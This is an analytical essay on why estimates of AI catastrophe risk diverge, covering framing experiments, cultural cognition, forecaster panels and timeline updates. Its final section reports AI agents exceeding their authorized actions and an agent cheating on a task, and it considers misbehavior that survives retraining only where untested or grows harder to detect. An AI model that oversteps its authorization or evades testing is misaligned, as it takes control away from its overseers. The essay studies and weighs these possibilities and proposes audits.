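In two German experiments, the effects depended on how people encountered AI. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, had 862 people read an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some versions emphasized progress and others risk. The versions also differed in whether they described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. People trusted AI more after reading the versions that emphasized progress, and the precise, machine-like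 description raised trust further.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labor shortages and then talked to one of two chatbots. "Kai" had a human face and a warm manner, while "InfoBot" had a picture of a chip and gave terse answers. This time the human-like version had the advantage, because it felt more like dealing with someone. Progress framing helped only indirectly, by reducing fear. Silva Luna and colleagues call the effects modest and say that the experiments were probably too small to detect weak indirect effects reliably. If a machine-like description raises trust in an article and a human-like one works better in conversation, which picture of AI is more reassuring may depend on the setting.

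### Emphasizing benefits, dangers or definitions

In these experiments, "framing" often means choosing which facts to emphasize, which is different from choosing what kind of thing to describe AI as. A person can read only about AI's dangers and still think of it as a tool.

Longer messages about AI seem to have larger effects. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) gave some people one sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Afterward, 55% supported AI development, compared with 58% of those who saw no such message. In another study, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's dangers, and their beliefs about its effects on jobs, health care and daily life became more negative by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. A similar article about benefits made these beliefs more positive by 0.40 points. But the articles gave reasons, so readers may have changed their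 minds simply because they learned something.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) dealt more directly with catastrophe in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms. Reading a few headlines can therefore change how much people worry about extinction. But these headlines, too, were claims about what AI will do, so the study doesn't show what changing the metaphor would do.

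Definitions bear more directly on what kind of thing AI is. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five definitions. All five presented AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and one added that it "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". People understood AI better afterward, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions also made people less likely to focus on AI as a conscious being. But everyone read a definition, so part of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice.

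The FrameWorks Institute then tested messages on 7,867 American adults. One set of messages varied whether the definition denied that AI is conscious and whether the message compared AI to an amplifier of society's biases or to a machine that shreds data and tapes it back together. The institute asked about bias, support for regulation, and misconceptions such as the belief that AI can work without people. It did not ask about human extinction or takeover, and none of its messages presented AI as anything like a species. If the framing explanation is right and the definitions do make AI seem less like a conscious agent, they should also lower estimates of the chance of takeover, but the institute's questions could not test this.

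### The metaphors people choose for themselves

Experimenters usually supply the metaphor, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people for their own. Between May 2023 and August 2024, nearly 13,000 Americans completed the sentence "AI is like … because …", giving 11,790 usable metaphors. The researchers grouped similar ones with software, then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god.

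They also used language models to measure how human-like and how warm each of the public's metaphors made AI seem. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. This is some evidence that seeing AI as an agent is not enough to make people afraid of it.

Metaphors and the impressions they conveyed together accounted for 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. People tended to trust AI more if they compared it to a god or a brain, and less if they compared it to a thief. The relationship is stronger than the experiments on wording would suggest, but it doesn't show that the metaphors came before the attitudes. Someone who believes AI companies have stolen artists' work has a reason both to distrust AI and to call it a thief.

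Trust is also a poor measure of how risky people think AI is. Someone may trust a chatbot with a tax return and still think its successors could take over the world. Anyone who compares AI to a god presumably thinks it is, or will be, very powerful. Cheng and colleagues also found that women, older people and people of color were more likely to describe AI in human terms. Age, sex and ethnicity could therefore affect both the metaphors people choose and how much they trust AI.

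### Metaphors in law and policy

In a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas listed 55 analogies for AI, covering what it is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for and what effects it has. He argues that analogies influence technology policy at several stages, from what engineers try to build and researchers study to what legislators and judges decide. Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons will tend to think of treaties and inspections, while someone who compares it to a consumer product will think of safety standards and lawsuits.

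In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about an analogy in lawsuits that authors had brought against AI companies for training models on their books. In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of competing works. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can produce countless competing books in almost no time. Both judges still ruled for the company on training. Chhabria did so because the authors had not presented enough evidence that their market would suffer.

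The schoolchild analogy carries over a prediction about competition from one case to another, and Chhabria objected specifically to that prediction. Once the judges had made it explicit, evidence about book sales could settle it. Lawyers and judges test analogies this way because an opponent is present to attack a weak analogy. People reading a crime report in a psychology experiment have no opponent to challenge its metaphors for them, which is a reason to expect metaphors to have less influence in a long expert debate than in a five-minute survey.

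Court cases and treaties, like the crime experiments, show metaphors influencing which *remedies* people favor. Two officials who favor different remedies may still agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Cultural worldview

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to worry about partly to defend the way of life they prefer. Accepting that industry is dangerous would justify regulating it, which gives people who value free enterprise a reason to doubt the danger and people who think markets produce unjust inequality a reason to believe in it.

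The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues turned this theory into questionnaires that place people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian values and the other from individualist to communitarian values. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), they surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about the technology. Some received no information, and others read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks. People with opposed cultural values gave similar answers when they had no information. Among those who had read the account, hierarchical individualists thought the benefits were greater than the risks, while egalitarian communitarians thought the risks were greater.

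Differences in starting estimates cannot easily explain this result, since people who had read nothing gave similar answers whatever their values. The two cultural groups must have given the same text different weight, or noticed different parts of it. Kahan and his colleagues also found that people already inclined to favor new technology were more likely to have learned about nanotechnology. A survey can therefore find that people who know more about a technology like it more, even if learning about it did not change their opinions. The correlation Field found between knowledge and opinion among AI researchers could have arisen in the same way.

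O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) applied similar measures to AI in *What Governs Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Governance?* They surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers about six uses of AI. Individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and skepticism about technology all helped predict people's attitudes. This fits Douglas and Wildavsky's theory, and because the study included technology workers, it is more relevant to expert opinion than most of the research on metaphor. But the survey measured attitudes toward using and regulating AI, so it doesn't show that cultural values change people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

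The theory also does not clearly predict which side each group should take on extinction. An individualist might dismiss the danger as an excuse for government control, but might equally fear an AI system that controls everyone. Egalitarians have reason to believe that powerful companies are building something dangerous, but some suspect that talk of extinction helps those companies by making their products sound impressive. Cultural loyalty is an unclear guide when the heads of AI companies are among the people giving the warnings.

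The cultural scales also don't measure the assumptions about the pace of change and long chains of reasoning that seemed to separate the skeptics from the concerned in 2023. Two egalitarian communitarians could easily disagree about both. Evidence that cultural values polarize the public therefore only indirectly supports the idea that general assumptions divide forecasters.

### From opinions to probabilities

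None of the metaphor experiments described here had participants estimate the probability of catastrophe, and none tested AI experts or experienced forecasters. Most measured trust or policy support among students or members of the public minutes after they read one short text. Field's reading experiment used experts, but it varied the arguments they read rather than the metaphors.

By a rough calculation, these results fall far short of explaining the gap in AI estimates. In the first crime experiment, which found one of the largest effects, the beast metaphor multiplied the odds of proposing enforcement by about 2.2. Multiplying the odds of AI extinction by the same amount would raise an estimate of 0.1% to 0.22%. To reach 25%, the odds would have to grow 333-fold. The comparison is loose, since the share of people who choose a policy is not one person's probability, and years of thinking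 of AI as a species may have a far larger effect than one word. But the published laboratory effects can explain the gap between experts only if they grow enormously with repetition.

### The missing experiment

To test the framing explanation properly, researchers would have to give experts the same facts, vary only what AI is compared to, and ask for the probability of one precisely defined outcome, such as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. They should compare the answers as odds, not as percentage points.

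Experimenters need to choose comparisons carefully, because "tiger" differs from "tool" in more than one way. A tiger acts for itself, and it is also frightening. In their 2015 reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky similarly argued that "problem", the word in the neutral version of the crime report, differs from "beast" in vividness and emotional force as well as in being literal. Experimenters could separate the effect of acting for itself from the effect of being frightening by using four comparisons like these.

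| | Reassuring | Frightening |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for itself | Guide dog | Tiger cub |
| Does nothing by itself | Pocket calculator | Unstable explosive |

If framing works by changing what kind of thing people think AI is, those who read about the guide dog and the tiger cub should rate the likelihood of a takeover differently from the other two groups. If the tiger cub and the explosive both raised estimates and the guide dog did not, fear would be the better explanation. A fifth group would read the facts without any comparison.

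Participants should also say whether they expect AI to have its own goals and whether people could switch it off. If a comparison changed the estimate only by changing these answers, it would be working through causal beliefs, which evidence can correct. Everyone would then read about a new incident, such as an agent cheating on a task, and say how probable the incident would be if AI were heading for catastrophe and if it were not. The ratio of these two probabilities would be each person's likelihood ratio. Half of the participants would read the comparison before the incident and half after it, as in the crime experiments. An effect only among those who read the comparison first would show that it changes how people read evidence.

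Such a study would need about 1,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations between two groups. Asking everyone for an estimate a few weeks beforehand would reduce this to around 470 per group, if the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8. A study with five groups would then need about 2,350 people, fewer than the 2,778 who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

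Even a well-run study that found no effect would leave open whether a picture of AI held for years affects risk estimates, because an expert who has thought of AI as software since college may ignore a paragraph about guide dogs. A better test would begin with people who have no settled picture yet. Universities could randomly assign new students to versions of an introductory AI course that teach the same material but organize it around different comparisons, then ask for their estimates a year or two later. Some students would drop out or discuss the course with students in other versions, but the study could show whether the picture people start with still affects their estimates once they know the facts.

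## Whether estimates move when evidence arrives

AI advanced faster between 2023 and 2026 than most forecasters had predicted, so those years are a natural test of the framing explanation. If people's pictures of AI determined their estimates, the news should barely have changed those estimates. But most of the news was about what AI can do, which is only weak evidence about whether AI will kill people. An unchanged p(doom) is therefore weaker evidence that someone's picture of AI is fixed than an unchanged timeline is.

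### The same people, nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between people, and the other half comes from each person's own uncertainty, which leaves plenty of room for them to revise their estimates.

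Surveys that reach new people each time are harder to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that forecasters have historically placed AGI about 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were asked. If a survey's median date is earlier than the previous survey's, the change may therefore reflect either learning or this habit. In the AI Impacts surveys, the estimated date for machines doing all tasks went from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 in 2023, which looks like learning, since a habit would keep the distance constant. Yet the LEAP experts' median for AGI in spring 2026 was 2050, also 24 years away, which is consistent with the habit.

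That spring, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its opening survey in summer 2025. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

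| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups halved. The superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest level changed from technology of the decade to technology of the century. But about 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. It is hard to see what would have made AI look much less important in those nine months, so many of the falls may be noise. If they are, so are many of the rises.

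The superforecasters' timelines have changed too. In the 2022 tournament, they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did. When LEAP began, the Forecasting Research Institute found few differences between the groups, and where they differed, the experts expected more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The tournament and LEAP had different members and defined advanced AI differently, but the change is still some evidence against the view that superforecasters have a fixed belief in slow change.

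Even so, the panel's estimates have tended to move too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025. Results on AI tests exceeded most of that survey's near-term forecasts. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI.

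### Whether alarm rose with speed

LEAP can't yet show whether timelines and catastrophe estimates move together, because it first included questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered only benefits.

The nearest earlier figure comes from the tournament, where AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. LEAP's experts gave 5% for much the same outcome. These figures show no sharp rise in concern to match the progress in AI. They don't prove that experts became less worried, though, because many of the tournament's experts already worked on existential risk and LEAP recruited more widely.

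We also shouldn't expect estimates to surge, given what the panel believes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a twelvefold difference. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Suppose someone accepts the 2100 figures, and leave out the intermediate scenario for simplicity. If their probability of rapid progress tripled from 20% to 60%, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. So a person can update on all the news about speed exactly as their causal beliefs require and still look stubborn to someone who watches only their p(doom).

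The experts' forecasts of economic growth follow a similar pattern. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by only 5% a year in 2050. That is more than double the recent rate, but far below the explosive growth that some AI insiders predict. Much of the panel seems to share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions limit what even very capable AI can do, and better AI test scores are little evidence against that view.

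These comparisons rely on panelists understanding the scenarios in the same way. The institute says that in its slow scenario AI is "merely a capable assistant". A critic complained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025) that the scenario asks people to imagine "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". If the critic is right, the 2% estimate applies to a world that already has very strong AI, and nobody on the panel has estimated the risk in a world where progress stalls.

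Readers also prompted the Forecasting Research Institute to correct how it reported one result. Its 23% for rapid progress had looked like a probability, but panelists were predicting what share of the panel would choose that label at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

### Forecasters who publish their revisions

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed record of changing timelines. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

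Two months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They forecast when AI will become an automated coder, meaning that an AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that the length of coding task AI can handle was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also reduced the length of task an automated coder would need to handle, from one that takes a person three years to one that takes a year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, this reduction alone would bring the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the change. A person's picture of AI could more easily influence the reduction, which was based on an impression, than the new doubling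 time, which was based on measurements.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The largest change came on November 10, five days after METR published an 11-week investigation of AI progress at Anthropic. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the main numbers. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined test score, and from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration.

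In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

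Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind this change. METR introduced the 80% with the words "We guess", and when it varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The public version of its report also leaves out the evidence that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. But some of the team's simpler methods did not depend on METR's estimate of AI's contribution. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

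So the team's dates have moved in both directions in response to evidence. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked many named forecasters and found that most shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, though Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, did not. Most lengthened them during 2025, including Amodei, Kokotajlo and Lifland, and everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 shortened them again. The forum version, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, warns that some of the ranges it plots are guesses at what the forecasters meant. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of experts and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years, though it treats none of the forecasts as especially reliable.

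The agreement between these forecasters is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they read each other and react to the same few reports. Mowshowitz (2026) collected responses to METR's findings in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, now expected superintelligence by 2030. The post also has a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

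Some of the older differences in timelines came from inputs that evidence could correct. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median moved from 2050 to roughly 2090 when researchers kept Cotra's model and her 2020 estimate of the computation required but replaced her other inputs with the tournament superforecasters' forecasts. Two people could therefore have agreed completely on the biological comparison and still differed by about forty years because they expected different trends in inputs such as AI spending.

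Published changes to estimates of catastrophe are harder to find. The AI Futures team brought its dates forward but gave no new probability of disaster, and its warning that companies are not on track to align such systems does not depend on the date. The closest example is Christiano, who in 2023 put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In November 2026 he put the chance of one within three years at about 50%, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. The later figure assumes that development runs as fast as possible, so the two are not strictly comparable, but his timeline and his level of concern do seem to have changed together.

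### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* how the audience's estimates changed. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions from Greg Kestin, a physicist, for about 35 minutes. Kestin had collected objections beforehand, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human text. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

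In surveys before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The question set no deadline. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

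| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers and experts arrived with similar estimates, but the people who knew least moved most, and by the end of the evening those who had known less were more worried. The larger shift among newcomers may seem to support the view that disagreement comes from ignorance. But if ignorance had been keeping their estimates low, learning should have brought them closer to the experts' estimates, and instead it took them further away.

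The pattern does not show that experts' pictures of AI were fixed, either, because someone who has already heard an argument should not update on hearing it again. The 20% who lowered their estimates were two people out of ten, which Kestin and Soares themselves call weak evidence.

The study has other problems. One of its authors gave the talk, and no comparison group heard a different one. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left unconvinced. Attendees rated their earlier knowledge only after the talk, when someone who had just learned a lot might decide that they had known very little before. The audience was also far from typical. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question, though that question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded.

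The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. By comparison, the odds given by the concerned and the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration differed by a factor of 333. The talk also mixed arguments, facts and comparisons, so the study can't show which persuaded people.

### People who changed their minds, and people who didn't

Gowers's account is unusual because his old objection, that an AI would first need to have desires, was about what kind of thing AI is. In January 2025 he raised it with Yudkowsky in a three-hour recorded conversation. The recording was never published, and Gowers suspects this was because he mostly offered objections that Yudkowsky had heard many times. At the time, Gowers was more worried about climate change than about AI.

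Three hours with one of the best-known advocates of the opposite view had little visible effect on Gowers. He started reading because of a decision by his colleague Jacob Tsimerman, who announced in 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman later asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute, and Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be. While drafting a post on the subject, Gowers learned disturbing details about the Hugging Face hack. Another mathematician gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner, and he finished it within a day.

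Gowers gave up an argument based on a picture of AI, which is some evidence that such pictures can change. But he gives no probability for either date and says he is too uncertain to recommend a position, so we can't tell how far he moved. We also can't tell from his account how much he was influenced by the book's arguments, by friends he respects, or by having just accepted a role that involved the question. He may not know himself, just as hardly any of the students in the first crime experiment noticed the metaphor's influence.

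Cases like his are also a biased sample, because a person who looks into extinction risk and decides it is nonsense has little reason to write a long post about it or join an institute. They show that people can change their minds, but not which way most people move. The best-documented moves toward lower concern come from the 2023 collaboration, where everyone had to report a final estimate whether or not it had changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median ended at 20%. News about society, rather than about AI, reassured some of the group's members.

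Reversals seem to come more easily where forecasts are scored quickly. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) said they were now close, after AI systems took five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition. He works with a company that builds such systems, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the leaderboard, which has no equivalent for forecasts of extinction.

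Other people have watched the same progress without becoming worried about extinction. Pinker still separated AI safety from AI doom in the essay he published 18 days after METR's report. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) contrasts how the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and the technology critic Paris Marx react to current AI. Shlegeris responded to the AI Futures forecast by putting the chance that misaligned AI ends normal life within a year at "maybe 20%". Marx has called such scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products.

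Someone who regards the warnings as advertising can discount each new one, however alarming it is. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians tried to answer this suspicion in a letter to the president of the Royal Society. Green (2026) explains in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that they wrote because people in their field can see "independently, and very clearly" how fast AI is developing. Most of them have no AI product to sell, so their testimony about speed is hard to dismiss. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because mathematicians have no special insight into that risk. The letter lists only those who agreed, so it doesn't show how common their opinion is among their colleagues.

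### One incident, two readings

When Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model widely, LEAP's forecasters interpreted the decision in opposite ways, even though they had the same facts and were forecasting the same event. Some took it as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to start restricting releases soon. Others thought governments would now have less need to act, because companies were restraining themselves.

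The agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 have divided people more deeply. AI agents went beyond what people had authorized them to do while working. Some describe this as over-persistence, a defect in a product that keeps pushing at a task when it should stop and ask. Others see early signs that the agents have goals of their own. The first description fits the picture of AI as a tool, and the second fits the picture of AI as something more like a species. We can't tell from a list of incidents alone which is right, but the two descriptions do lead to different expectations.

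| What to check | If the agent merely persists too long | If the agent has goals of its own |
|---|---|---|
| When it breaks rules | When a rule stands in the way of its task | Also when breaking a rule does nothing for the task |
| What the violations have in common | Little, because they depend on the task | They serve the same ends, such as gaining access, across unrelated tasks |
| What happens after retraining | The behavior fades, on new tasks too | It fades where developers test and survives elsewhere |
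| What happens in more capable models | It becomes rarer | It becomes harder to detect |

The last row is the most troublesome, because misbehavior that becomes harder to detect will look as if it has become rarer. Researchers would need tests that an agent cannot tell apart from ordinary work, or a way to examine the model's internals.

Even a clear answer might not bring the risk estimates closer together. A worried person who believes in instrumental convergence could accept that every incident so far was over-persistence and remain just as worried, since over-persistence in a much more capable system might be enough to cause a disaster. An unworried person could accept that today's agents have something like goals and still trust engineers to correct them. The two would be disagreeing about control, and the more relevant evidence would be whether fixes that work on one generation of models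 keep working on the next.

The disclosed cases can't show that, because they don't come with the total number of runs. Ten incidents in a thousand runs would mean something very different from ten in a billion. The company that sells the agents also decides what to disclose. An outside auditor could count the violations in a random sample of runs before and after each fix. If both sides wrote down beforehand the rates they expected, either would find it much harder to interpret the result to fit its existing view.
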